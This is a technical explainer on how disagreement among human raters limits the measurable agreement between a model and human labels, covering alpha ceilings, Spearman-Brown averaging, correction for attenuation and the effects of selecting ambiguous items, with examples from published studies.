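The best model has an advantage because comparing it with a human includes only one person's departures from the common view, while comparing two humans includes two people's. A model that imitated human raters perfectly would lose this advantage. If it said "yes" to the sleeping pills reply 60% of the time, as human raters do, and matched their rate on every other reply, its alpha against one rater would equal human-human alpha.

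### The same alpha can go with different ceilings

The ceiling on a model's score falls between the two limits, at a point that depends on how the disagreement is spread over the items. Two datasets that both have a human-human alpha of 0.5 can therefore have different ceilings.

In one dataset, raters are unanimous on half the items and label the other half as if by coin flip. Because s is always 0, 1 or −1, the averages of s² and |s| are both 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.50. The best model matches every rater on the clear items and matches a given rater half the time on the rest, as another human would.

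In the other dataset, every item is equally uncertain, with about 85% of raters on one side. |s| is 0.71 for every item, so the ceiling is also 0.71. The model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other, because it can pick the majority side on every item while each rater sometimes picks the minority side.

| Human-human alpha | Ceiling if items are either clear or coin flips | Ceiling if all items are equally uncertain |
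|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The common claim is therefore correct in one special case, the middle column. Real datasets usually fall in between. For example, if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, human-human alpha is 0.33 and the ceiling is 0.50.

The old rule of thumb is roughly right for labels that pass the usual cut-offs. It is least accurate when humans barely agree, which is also when people most want to know the limit on a model's score. At a human-human alpha of 0.10, the best possible model might score 0.10 or 0.30.

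Low agreement still limits a model's score, because its expected score against one rater can't exceed the square root of human-human alpha. If human-human alpha is 0.04, no model can be expected to score above 0.20, though one might do so by luck on a small sample.

There is some evidence that disputed items usually aren't coin flips. Nakamura and colleagues took the texts on which two of their three raters had disagreed and checked how often language models matched the third. If the labels had been coin flips, no model could have been expected to match more than half the time. The 13 models averaged about 66% in the seven studies with higher human agreement and 65% in the other seven. So the ceiling on a model's score in those studies was probably above human-human alpha.

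### A simulated model that beats its raters

Richie and colleagues tested the claim with simulated raters, which let them control how much the raters disagreed. They drew a number for each item from a bell curve and turned it into a probability of "yes", so that items near the middle were close to coin flips and items at the ends were fairly clear. Two simulated raters labelled the items independently, using the same probabilities. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 items with one label each, half from each rater, and tested it on 100 more.

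Over 100 repetitions, the raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with a rater averaged 0.35. On F1 the figures were 0.58 and 0.67. (The raters' own F1 of 0.58 against a kappa of 0.16 shows why comparing a model's F1 with a human kappa is unfair.)

The derivation gives almost the same answer without a simulation. For this mix of items, the average of s² is about 0.17 and the average of |s| is about 0.35. The model had reached its ceiling even though it learned from very noisy labels, with only one per training item, because the noise mostly cancelled out over 1,000 items.

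Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder for the model. They varied how consistent the raters were, made one rater stricter than the other, hid some of the relevant information from the model, and sometimes made the model randomise its answers as a human might. The model's score was still higher than human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations, though sometimes only narrowly. In all eight exceptions the raters used information hidden from the model, and in seven the model also randomised its answers.

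Differences in strictness between raters helped the model. When one rater says "yes" too readily and the other too rarely, a model trained on both learns a standard between theirs, so it agrees with each rater more than they agree with each other.

This also helps explain why so many people believed the claim. Older models missed a lot of what humans noticed, so they usually scored below human agreement. Among the systems in Boguslav and Cohen's data that didn't beat human agreement, the median score was 0.59 and median human agreement was 0.76. Scores also tended to be higher on tasks where humans agreed more, so people could easily conclude that human agreement was limiting the models' scores.

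### Rare labels change the best strategy

The two bounds still hold when "yes" is rare, but the ceiling is no longer the average of |s|, and a model that follows the majority view may score very poorly.

Suppose the company has 900 replies that no rater would flag and 100 that would each be flagged by 40% of raters. Two raters agree on 95% of replies, and human-human alpha is 0.38. Most raters would call any given reply harmless, so a model that follows the majority flags nothing. It agrees with a rater on 96% of replies, but model-human alpha is −0.02.

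A model that flags all 100 borderline replies matches a rater less often, 94% of the time, but its alpha is 0.54, the highest a model can reach here. That maximum lies between 0.38 and its square root, 0.61. Using the average of |s| would have given a maximum of 0.92, which is impossible.

When positives are rare, finding them raises alpha a lot, so the model with the highest alpha flags some replies that fewer than half of raters would flag. In this example, flagging a few more replies would raise alpha as long as more than about 30% of raters would flag each one. F1 works in a similar way, so *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses optimised cut-offs to calculate the best F1 a model could get on emotion labels.

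A model's alpha can therefore fall far below its ceiling just because the model's cut-off is 50%. Choosing a different cut-off on separate data takes little effort and is worth trying before blaming the model or the raters.

The bounds don't need balanced labels, so they apply to the seven studies in which Nakamura and colleagues agreed least. The square root of human-human alpha in each study gives an average upper limit of about 0.49, counting the one slightly negative alpha as zero. The best model scored 0.44, which is clearly above the humans' average of 0.28 and may be close to the limit. These limits are rough because each study had only 100 texts.

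### More than two labels

With several unordered labels, the best model gives each item its most popular label. Inoshita states that the lowest possible error against one random rater is one minus the share of raters who would choose that label. If 50% of raters would call a message angry, 30% sad and 20% disgusted, the best model labels it angry and matches a random rater 50% of the time, while two random raters would match each other only 38% of the time.

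If all labels are equally common, the ceiling again lies between human-human alpha and its square root. It reaches the square root only if every item is equally uncertain and the minority votes are spread evenly over the other labels.

*TripScore* (2025), a project on travel planning, makes both of these assumptions for data with three labels. Its raters matched each other 72% of the time, and it calculates from this that a typical rater would match the true label 84% of the time. A perfect model would therefore also match a typical rater 84% of the time. If the three labels were equally common, the human-human alpha would be 0.58 and the ceiling would be 0.76. The real ceiling may be lower, because 0.76 is the top of the possible range.

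For ordered ratings, the most common label may not be the best one. Suppose 40% of raters would give a reply a severity of 1, 30% would give it a 4 and 30% a 5. Under nominal alpha, the best label for the model to give is 1. Under squared differences, a label near the average of 3.1 has the smallest error, even though nobody would rate the reply a 3.

### Averaging several raters raises the ceiling

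So far, the model has been compared with one rater. If the company averages several people's severity ratings and compares the model with that average, much of the noise in the individual ratings cancels out.

The Spearman-Brown formula, from 1910, gives the size of the effect. If r is the reliability of one rater's ratings, which is human-human alpha with interval distances, then

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

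The formula gives the agreement you would expect between the averages of two separate panels of k raters. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested it on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of the words in each of 353 pairs. They collected 13 new ratings per pair, twice. Alpha between single ratings from the two collections was 0.574. Alpha between the two sets of 13-rating averages was 0.940, close to the 0.946 the formula predicts.

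A model that knew the true value of every item would do better still, because only one side of the comparison would contain noise. Its correlation with the average is the square root of the average's reliability:

| Raters averaged | Reliability (one rater: 0.36) | Ceiling | Reliability (one rater: 0.10) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
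| 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

When individual raters have an alpha of only 0.10, a model could still in principle score 0.83 against the average of 20 of them. A human-human alpha of 0.10 is therefore little use for setting a limit on a model's score unless you also know how many ratings went into the reference.

People who test sound and video quality have reached the same result. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive it from the variance of the votes, assuming that the average approaches the true quality as votes accumulate. Their figures for one speech test with about 3.5 votes per file imply that a perfect predictor could correlate at most 0.86 with the files' average votes. For another test, with about 28 votes per file, the limit is 0.99.

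Mistaking agreement between single raters for the ceiling on a model's score has led researchers to dismiss datasets that were still useful. Richie and colleagues describe how, in 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen noted that language models had reached human agreement on WordSim-353 and similar datasets, concluded that these datasets could no longer measure progress, and collected a new one. Agreement between single raters on WordSim-353 is about 0.6, but researchers score models against the average ratings, whose reliability is about 0.95. A perfect model could therefore get a correlation of about 0.97, so there was still plenty of room for better models on the old data.

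### Essay scoring

Similarly, essay-scoring researchers often compare a model's quadratic weighted kappa with the kappa between two human graders. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, argues that this standard is too low and derives two better ones for essays with two graders each.

The first is the theoretical ceiling, which is the square root of the reliability of the two-grader average, as above. The second is the score of a model whose errors are as large as one human grader's. Uto calls it the human-like ceiling, though a good model can beat it. It equals the square root of the product of one grader's reliability and the average's reliability.

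Uto simulated 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10, had two simulated graders add random errors, and scored an ideal model, which knew the true scores, against the rounded average of the two grades. These are the average kappas over 100 repetitions:

| Typical size of a grader's error, in points | Between the two graders | Estimated score of a human-like model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
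| 1 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.797 |

With the largest errors, two graders agree at 0.48 and an ideal model gets 0.80. Anyone who took 0.48 as the limit would stop improving a model that could still score much higher.

This can happen with real essays too. ELLIPSE is a set of essays by English learners. Pairs of graders from a pool of 26 scored the essays on six qualities, such as grammar and vocabulary. Averaged over the six, kappa between the graders is 0.50, a model that graded like one more human would get 0.58, and the theoretical ceiling is 0.82. A specialised scoring model called MTAA got 0.69, though on a different division of the essays. It seems to agree with the average grade better than one more grader would, but it is still below the ceiling.

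### Predicting the average exactly can cost points

Alpha and quadratic weighted kappa depend on the scale of the predictions, unlike correlation, so a model that exactly predicts each item's average rating scores below the square-root ceiling on both.

Suppose ratings from one person have a variance of 1 and a reliability of r. The true averages then have a variance of only r, since the rest of the variance in a single rating is noise. If the model predicts these averages exactly, its average squared difference from a rater is 1 − r. Expected disagreement over the pooled predictions and ratings is 1 + r. So

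alpha against one rater = 1 − (1 − r)/(1 + r) = 2r/(1 + r)

When r is 0.36, this is 0.53. To reach 0.60, the model's predictions must vary as much as one person's ratings, which means moving each prediction 1.67 times as far from the overall average. If that average is 3, a prediction of 4 becomes 4.67.

Stretching makes the predictions less accurate, raising their average squared difference from a rater from 0.64 to 0.80. Alpha still goes up because expected disagreement rises by a larger proportion. If the company wants to know how severe raters find a reply on average, it should use the unstretched predictions, even though their alpha is lower.

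As Uto notes, developers usually train essay-scoring models to minimise squared error, which pushes the models towards predicting averages. Uto's ceiling assumes predictions with the same mean and variance as the human scores. On ELLIPSE, a standard model had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores but a kappa of 0.54. Part of the gap may come from its predictions varying less than the human scores.

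Yes/no labels avoid the problem because the model must answer yes or no. On the panel where raters are right 80% of the time, a model that answers with the exact shares, 0.8 or 0.2, gets an alpha of 0.53 with interval distances. Rounding its answers to 1 and 0 stretches them and raises alpha to 0.60. The loss from exact predictions is also small when the reference is an average of many ratings. With five raters per item and r at 0.36, exact predictions get 0.85 and stretched ones get 0.86.

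### Majority labels don't follow the same formula

Wong and Paritosh say they know of no equivalent of the Spearman-Brown formula for majority labels, and call for one. The two datasets with an alpha of 0.5 show why no such formula can rely only on alpha and the number of raters.

If half the items are clear and half are coin flips, the majority label of five raters on a coin-flip item is also a coin flip. The best possible model's alpha against the majority label is then 0.50, and it would be the same with 500 raters. If all the items are equally uncertain, with 85% of raters favoring one label, the majority of five picks that label on 97% of items, and the highest possible alpha is 0.95.

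Averaged labels don't have this problem. If the model can answer with a number, its ceiling against the share of five raters who said "yes" is 0.91 for both datasets. On an item where raters are equally likely to say "yes" or "no", the model can answer 0.5, which predicts the share well but is useless for predicting the majority. Keeping the shares instead of majority labels is therefore worth considering when raters split evenly on many items.

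*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much single raters and a pooled reference can differ in reliability. It reanalyses three software datasets, including one in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Human-human alpha was 0.23, and models were scored against the median of the nine ratings. For an average of nine ratings, Spearman-Brown gives a reliability of 0.73 and a ceiling of about 0.85, and the ceiling for the median is probably similar.

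The students' low agreement can't explain why Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.17 to 0.19 against the students' median. Those scores are close to the students' agreement with each other, 0.23, but one student compared with the median of the other eight got 0.40. Uto's formula predicts the same score for a human-like model. CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a score, got 0.52.

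In another of the datasets, six people rated how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for code changes. Alpha among the six was 0.69. GPT-4 reached 0.75 against their median rating, but one person reached 0.78 against the median of the other five. He et al. found that the best model from each original study scored below a held-out human on all nine comparisons, although the gap on code readability could have been due to chance.

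### When a model can exceed the ceiling

These limits apply to a model that gives one answer per item without knowing who the rater is. Suppose 60% of raters think all information about dangerous doses is harmful, and the other 40% think none of it is. A model that knows which group a rater belongs to could predict that person's label on the sleeping pills reply every time, while a model that doesn't know can be right at most 60% of the time. Some researchers build models of individual raters, and the limit for those models is higher.

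Under Inoshita's definition, the ceiling also depends on the population of raters, the guidelines, the context and the list of labels. If nurses replace the crowdworkers, p changes for every medical reply, and so does the ceiling.

Mistakes that raters share don't lower the calculated limit on a model's score, but they change which model can reach it. Uto warns that if graders are all biased in the same direction, a model that predicted the true scores would fall short of the limit. A model that had learned the graders' bias could still reach it, as in the painkiller example.

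If a model scores clearly above its ceiling without information about the raters, something has usually gone wrong. Inoshita treats such a score as a warning and lists three possible explanations: the ceiling estimate is too low, the test labels leaked into the model's training data, or the model and the ceiling were measured under different rules. The last mistake is easy to make, for example by scoring the model against the majority label but using a ceiling for single raters.

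## Estimating the limit and scoring the model against it

To find the ceiling for a real dataset, you first have to estimate how reliable its labels are. Researchers do this in several ways and often call every result a ceiling or an upper bound, but some of these numbers are the score of a typical human rater, which a good model can beat.

Take the panel from the earlier sections, where five raters are each right on 80% of replies and human-human alpha is 0.36. Suppose the reference for each reply is now the share of raters who said "yes". With thousands of replies, the usual procedures would give these correlations:

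| Procedure | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater against the average of the other four | 0.50 | A typical rater |
| Each rater against the average of all five | 0.70 | A typical rater, inflated by the rater's own label |
| Part of the panel against the rest (two raters against three) | 0.58 | The reliability of about half a panel |
| Square root of the reliability of the five-rater average | 0.86 | The ceiling |

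A model that is always right would get 0.86. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 0.69, just below the 0.70 that some papers would report as the upper bound, even though it makes half as many mistakes as any of the raters.

Correlation ignores whether a model is stricter or more lenient than the raters. If that matters, report alpha with interval distances as well.

### Leaving one rater out

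We can estimate how well a typical human does by correlating each rater's labels with the average of the other raters' labels on each item, then averaging these correlations across raters.

A good model can score higher than this. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, compared an automatic fluency scorer with the average rating that about 80 trained raters gave to each of 130 English learners. The scorer combines measurements such as pause length with a language model's judgement. An average rater had a correlation of 0.62 with the consensus. The scorer got 0.82, higher than 81% of the raters did. An average of 80 ratings is so reliable that a perfect scorer would get 0.99, so 0.62 was not a ceiling, despite the paper's title.

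The two limits can also be far apart on a small panel. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), the language model Qwen2.5-32B rated 1,600 news summaries that three experts had also rated. On relevance, the model's correlation with the experts' average was 0.594, about the same as one expert's correlation with the other two (0.595) but well below the ceiling of 0.845.

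The comparison slightly favours the model, because its reference averages three people and each expert's reference averages only two. With a panel of five, the effect is small. A sixth rater would get 0.52 against all five, while one of the five would get 0.50 against the other four. Scoring the model against the same reduced averages as the humans avoids the problem.

Crowdsourced data often have few labels per rater. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people how strongly they associated phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" with women, men and non-binary people. Each person rated only about 16 phrases per gender, so one rater's correlation is very noisy and only the average over many raters is informative. Wan and colleagues reported this average alongside the ceiling when they tested 16 language models.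 For associations with women and non-binary people, the models' correlations were around or above the typical rater's.

### Dividing the panel in half

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the averaged label. One way to estimate that reliability is to split each item's raters randomly into two halves, average the labels in each half, and correlate the averages across items. This gives the reliability of half a panel, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to the reliability of the full panel. For the panel above, a half-panel reliability of 0.58 becomes a full-panel reliability of 0.73, so the ceiling is about 0.86.

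It's best to repeat this with many random divisions and average the results, because a single division can give an unrepresentative result by chance. A confidence interval has to come from resampling items, not from the spread across divisions, because every division uses the same items.

The two halves must not share any labels. *RHO-PERFECT* (Cumlin, 2026) tested a procedure from speech research that correlates the average of a random half of the raters with the average of all of them. On a dataset of speech clips, this gave a reliability of 0.72, while two groups with no raters in common had a correlation of only 0.30.

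Resampling has a milder version of this problem. Wong and Paritosh drew new sets of 13 ratings per item, with replacement, from one of their word-similarity datasets and treated each set as a new panel. The estimated reliability was 0.943, close to the 0.940 they got from two real panels. But the resampled panels all share the noise of the same 13 raters, which raises the estimate only slightly when that noise is small. If the true reliability were 0.50, the same method would give about 0.68.

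### Items with unequal noise

Many datasets have more ratings on some items than on others. Cumlin gives a formula for the ceiling that allows for this:

ceiling = √(1 − N/V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. N, the part of V that comes from noise, is the average of s²/n over all items, where n is the number of ratings on an item and s² is their variance (dividing by n − 1). On the five-rater panel, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, V is 0.122 and N is 0.032, so the ceiling is 0.86, as before.

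The formula uses each item's own noise, so it doesn't assume that raters disagree equally on every item. With yes/no labels, disagreement varies because an item that divides raters evenly is much noisier than one that nearly everybody labels the same way. When every item has the same number of ratings, the formula is the same as the simplest version of the intraclass correlation, so it helps most when the number of ratings varies between items.

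Cumlin checked the formula by dividing the raters of four datasets into two groups and comparing the groups' averages. In MovieLens, where films had between 5 and 583 ratings, the averages had a correlation of 0.73. The formula predicted 0.72 from one group alone, and a standard intraclass correlation predicted 0.90. The formula did worst on the speech clips, where it predicted 0.27 and the actual correlation was 0.30. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

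*SCRIBE* (2026) handles unequal numbers of ratings differently. Its items had 8 to 20 ratings, so *SCRIBE* drew eight at random for each item, calculated the reliability, the ceiling and the models' scores on that draw, and averaged the results over 20 draws. The ceilings were between about 0.85 and 0.92. Averaging the ratings themselves across draws would bring back nearly all the original ratings, making the reference more reliable than the eight ratings used to calculate the ceiling.

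You should calculate a separate ceiling for each subset of items you report. Cumlin did this for DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good a speech recording sounds:

| Recordings | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Model as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 92% |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 76% |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 56% |

Noise in the raters' labels accounts for some of the drop on the distorted recordings. But the model also falls further below its ceiling there, so it seems to be worse at judging them.

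### The upper bound in JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels. To get an upper bound, they picked one human label per item at random, compared these labels with the aggregated human labels, and averaged the agreement over 1,000 draws.

This bound estimates how well a typical rater does, so a model can exceed it. GPT-4o's ratings of computer-generated recipes had a correlation of 0.78 with the aggregated human ratings, above the upper bound of 0.65. Bavaresco and colleagues say this can happen because the bounds are estimates and contain errors. A simpler explanation is that 0.65 isn't a limit. Human-human alpha on the recipes was 0.41, which would put the ceiling at about 0.82 with three ratings per recipe and higher with more.

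The bound is also inflated because the aggregate includes the rater's own label. If three raters chose their ratings at random, each would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of the three. Three of the datasets with three raters per item had a human-human alpha between 0.08 and 0.11, but their upper bounds were 0.56, 0.62 and 0.62. Those bounds come almost entirely from raters' agreement with their own labels.

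The procedure comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, which compares models with measurements of brain activity, scores a model against each person separately and then averages the scores. No model can score higher this way than the prediction that best fits all the people in the test, so that prediction's score is a real upper limit. Bavaresco and colleagues instead score models against the aggregate, which contains less noise than one person's labels, so the limit doesn't apply.

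*Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds a lower limit by leaving out one person at a time, fitting the best prediction to the others and testing it on the person left out. The true model's expected score should lie between the lower and upper limits. On the five-rater panel, these limits are 0.50 and 0.70. They estimate a typical rater's agreement with the average, but they also lie on either side of 0.60, the ceiling that a model that is always right reaches against a single rater.

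### Correcting a score for unreliable labels

You can divide a model's score by the ceiling instead of comparing the two. The result estimates how well the model would agree with labels that had no noise.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of replies and a rater from the panel is right on 80%. The model's alpha against that rater is 0.24. Dividing this by the square root of human-human alpha, which is 0.60, gives 0.40. This equals the model's alpha against the true labels, where it is wrong on 30% of replies and expected disagreement is 0.5 (1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.40).

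The division works because a rater's mistakes shrink the model's alpha by a constant factor. Here the rater's alpha with the true labels is 0.60 and the model's is 0.40. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model's alpha with the rater is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. You can't measure the 0.60 without the true labels. But two such raters whose mistakes are unrelated have an alpha of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 with each other, so you can get the 0.60 by taking the square root of 0.36.

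The model's score has to be divided by the ceiling for the reference used. Against the majority label of five raters, the same model gets 0.35 and the ceiling is 0.88, so the ratio is again 0.40. Dividing by 0.60 would give 0.59, which makes the model look much better than it is. To estimate the 0.88 from data, you would need ten raters per item, so that you could compare the majority label of five with that of the other five. The alpha between those two labels would be 0.78, and its square root is 0.88.

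Spearman published this correction in 1904 for correlations. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, adapted it to compare two panels that labelled the same items. They first compute cross-kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which every pair of labels has one from each panel. They then normalise it:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / (√reliability of panel 1 × √reliability of panel 2)

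Here a panel's reliability is the agreement between its own raters. A model that always gives the same answer to the same item has a reliability of 1, so the formula reduces to dividing model-human agreement by the square root of human-human agreement. Both this formula and Spearman's original correction would also adjust for a model that changes its answers between runs. That adjustment is unsuitable if you will run the model once per item, because its inconsistency will affect your results.

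Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, which came from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. These are some of the results:

| Emotion | Panels | Agreement within each panel | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
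| Love | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest rarely agreed about awe, mostly because raters within each city rarely agreed about it either. On contentment, raters agreed fairly well within each city but not at all between cities. The raw cross-kappas, 0.08 for awe and −0.03 for contentment, are both near zero, and only the normalised values show how different the two cases are.

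### Ratings of how safe a street feels

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues used the correction in a planner for walking routes (*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, 2026). One model captions each street photo, and a classifier uses the caption to label the perceived risk as low, neutral or high. To test the classifier, the researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photos from Huddersfield, in northern England. People rated how safe they would feel in each place on a scale of 1 to 5, and two people rating the same photo differed by 1.17 points on average.

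The classifier's correlation with the average ratings was 0.26. To estimate the ceiling, the researchers split each photo's raters in half 2,000 times. The halves had an average correlation of 0.356, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.525. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, 0.725, but the paper mistakenly gives it as 0.737. With either value, the classifier reached about 36% of the ceiling, which is a corrected correlation of about 0.36.

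Parkinson and colleagues estimate, from an average of 7.4 ratings per photo, that a single rating has a reliability of 0.138. Such noisy ratings explain only the gap between 0.26 and 0.36 in the classifier's score, and most of the distance to a perfect score comes from the classifier itself.

The researchers note that the 0.138 is approximate because the number of ratings per photo varied widely. Sixteen photos had about 64 ratings each, while the others had about 5.5. Using 5.5 instead of 7.4 raises the estimated single-rating reliability to about 0.17.

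They also tried a second system that had done 44% better on a benchmark, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.25, no better than the first system's. The paper suggests that something outside the models may be limiting both. Noise in the ratings can't be the cause, since the ceiling is far higher. The two systems' predictions correlated at only 0.155 with each other, so an equal mix of them would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the ratings, well above either one alone.

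### When the correction fails

The correction becomes useless when human-human alpha is close to zero, because it then divides by a tiny, uncertain number. If a model's alpha with a human is 0.10, the corrected value is 0.33 when human-human alpha is 0.09, 0.50 when it is 0.04, and 1 when it is 0.01. With two raters and 100 evenly mixed items, an estimate of 0.04 has a confidence interval of about ±0.20, which includes all three of these human-human alphas and also negative values, which have no real square root.

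Resampling the items, then recomputing both alphas and their ratio each time, shows how uncertain the corrected value is. If human-human alpha is zero or negative in more than a few resamples, the data can't support a correction, and it's better to report the two alphas separately.

Corrected values can also exceed 1, which Wong and colleagues say happens occasionally with Spearman's formula. Sampling error can cause this, as can using the wrong reliability. On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries in JUDGE-BENCH with three raters per item, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.59 with the average rating. The reported human-human alpha of 0.11 implies a ceiling of about 0.52, so the corrected value would be 1.13, which is impossible for a true correlation. One possible reason is that alpha counts differences in strictness between raters as disagreement, while correlation may be unaffected by them, so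 a ceiling based on alpha can be too low for a correlation.

With yes/no labels, the correction can be too small, because the ceiling against one rater may be lower than the square root of human-human alpha. On the earlier dataset, where half the items were clear and half were coin flips, the best possible model gets 0.50. The correction raises this only to 0.71, so the model wrongly appears to have room to improve.

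A harder problem to detect is that the correction assumes the model and the raters make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that on 10% of replies, such as those recommending a dangerous dose of painkillers, the raters see things the wrong way round and are right only 20% of the time. Human-human alpha is still 0.36, because the raters are all misled in the same way. The effect on the model's corrected score depends on whether it is misled too:

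| Model | Alpha with one rater | Corrected | True alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled on the same 10% of replies | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Not misled | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The correction ranks the two models in the wrong order because it removes the noise that varies from rater to rater but leaves the view that these raters share, including their shared mistakes. That is why Narayanan found that the experts' average ratings and those of a crowdworker panel were each reliable but almost uncorrelated with each other.

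The estimated ceiling can also be too high if raters have seen one another's scores, as Narayanan's three experts had in the second of two rounds.

### Ceilings that come from the test labels

If you use the same labels to calculate the ceiling and to score the model, the ceiling can come out too high. Suppose raters are equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to a reply. Three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2-1 otherwise, so on average 75% of the labels are on the larger side. This gives a ceiling of 75% for how often a model can match a random rater, but a model could reach it only if it had already seen those three labels. Even the best model would match a new rater 50% of the time.

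Inoshita avoids this circularity by dividing the raters of each text into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the model. This is sound but leaves few raters for each purpose. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has about 3.4 raters per text, and a text with three raters leaves two for the ceiling and one for the score.

With so few labels, the ceiling also depends heavily on the estimation method. Inoshita used several methods to estimate what share of one emotion classifier's errors no model could have avoided, and the results ranged from 38% to 103%. The lowest came from the raw label shares after removing some disagreement as carelessness, and the highest came from methods that correct for having few raters. At least the highest must be wrong, since the share can't exceed 100%.

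Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. More raters would help narrow the range of ceiling estimates. The range was about half as wide on a dataset with about 8.5 raters per text as on GoEmotions with its emotions grouped into four categories.

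## Reading alpha near zero or below zero on ambiguous subsets

On a subset of ambiguous items, the human raters often have an alpha near or below zero, and the model seems to do better than they do. If researchers picked the items because the raters had disagreed on them, that selection explains both results, and even a model that labels at random will look better than the humans.

### How picking split items fixes alpha

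Suppose the company selects only the replies on which its five crowdworkers split 3-2. Observed disagreement on this subset is exactly 0.6. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, expected disagreement is 0.5, and human-human alpha is 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.20. With that balance of labels, alpha has to take this value, because the company has excluded every reply on which the crowdworkers agreed more.

The value depends on the size of the panel. These are the results for large, evenly mixed subsets:

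| Raters per item | Splits kept | Observed disagreement | Human-human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1-1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 2-1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 3-2 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 4-1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50-50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |

When every item divides raters as evenly as possible, alpha can be −1 with two raters and −0.01 with 100. Comparing alpha on the ambiguous subsets of two datasets therefore means little if their panels differ in size. An uneven overall mix of labels lowers alpha further. If every reply gets three "yes" votes out of five, expected disagreement is 0.48 and alpha is −0.25.

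On the 3-2 replies, a model that flips a coin matches any one rater half the time, so its alpha against one rater is 0. A model that always gives the majority label matches three of the five raters, so its alpha is 0.20. Both are higher than the humans' alpha of −0.20.

Another human would be too. On the panel from the earlier sections, where every rater is right 80% of the time, about 26% of replies split 3-2. These are the scores on those replies:

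| Who labels the 3-2 replies | Alpha against one rater |
|---|---|
| The five raters, against each other | −0.20 |
| A model that flips a coin | 0.00 |
| A sixth rater, right 80% of the time | 0.07 |
| A model that is always right | 0.12 |
| A model that copies the majority label | 0.20 |

The company didn't use the sixth rater's labels to choose the replies, but the sixth rater is no better than the other five. A model that copies the majority scores higher than one that labels every reply correctly, because the majority is wrong on a fifth of these replies and the copy repeats those mistakes.

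All the replies on this panel are equally ambiguous. Each would get the right label from 80% of possible raters, so a 3-2 split only means that two or three of the five raters happened to mislabel the reply.

Picking the replies on which all five raters agreed has the opposite effect. The five raters then get an alpha of 1.00 by construction, while the sixth rater gets 0.60, so a model as good as any human would look much worse than the five raters.

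### The same arithmetic in MNLI

Elangovan and colleagues recommend dividing items by how far the humans agreed and reporting alpha for each group. They did this for MNLI, with its five raters and three labels, where the overall alphas were 0.70 between humans and 0.72 between Claude Sonnet 3 and the majority label. These are the groups:

| Items | Share of items | Human-human alpha | Model-majority alpha |
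|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Of those, items where all three labels occur | 3% | −0.06 | 0.39 |

The model seems to outperform the humans on items where the humans disagreed and to fall short on items where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion that models approximate the human majority.

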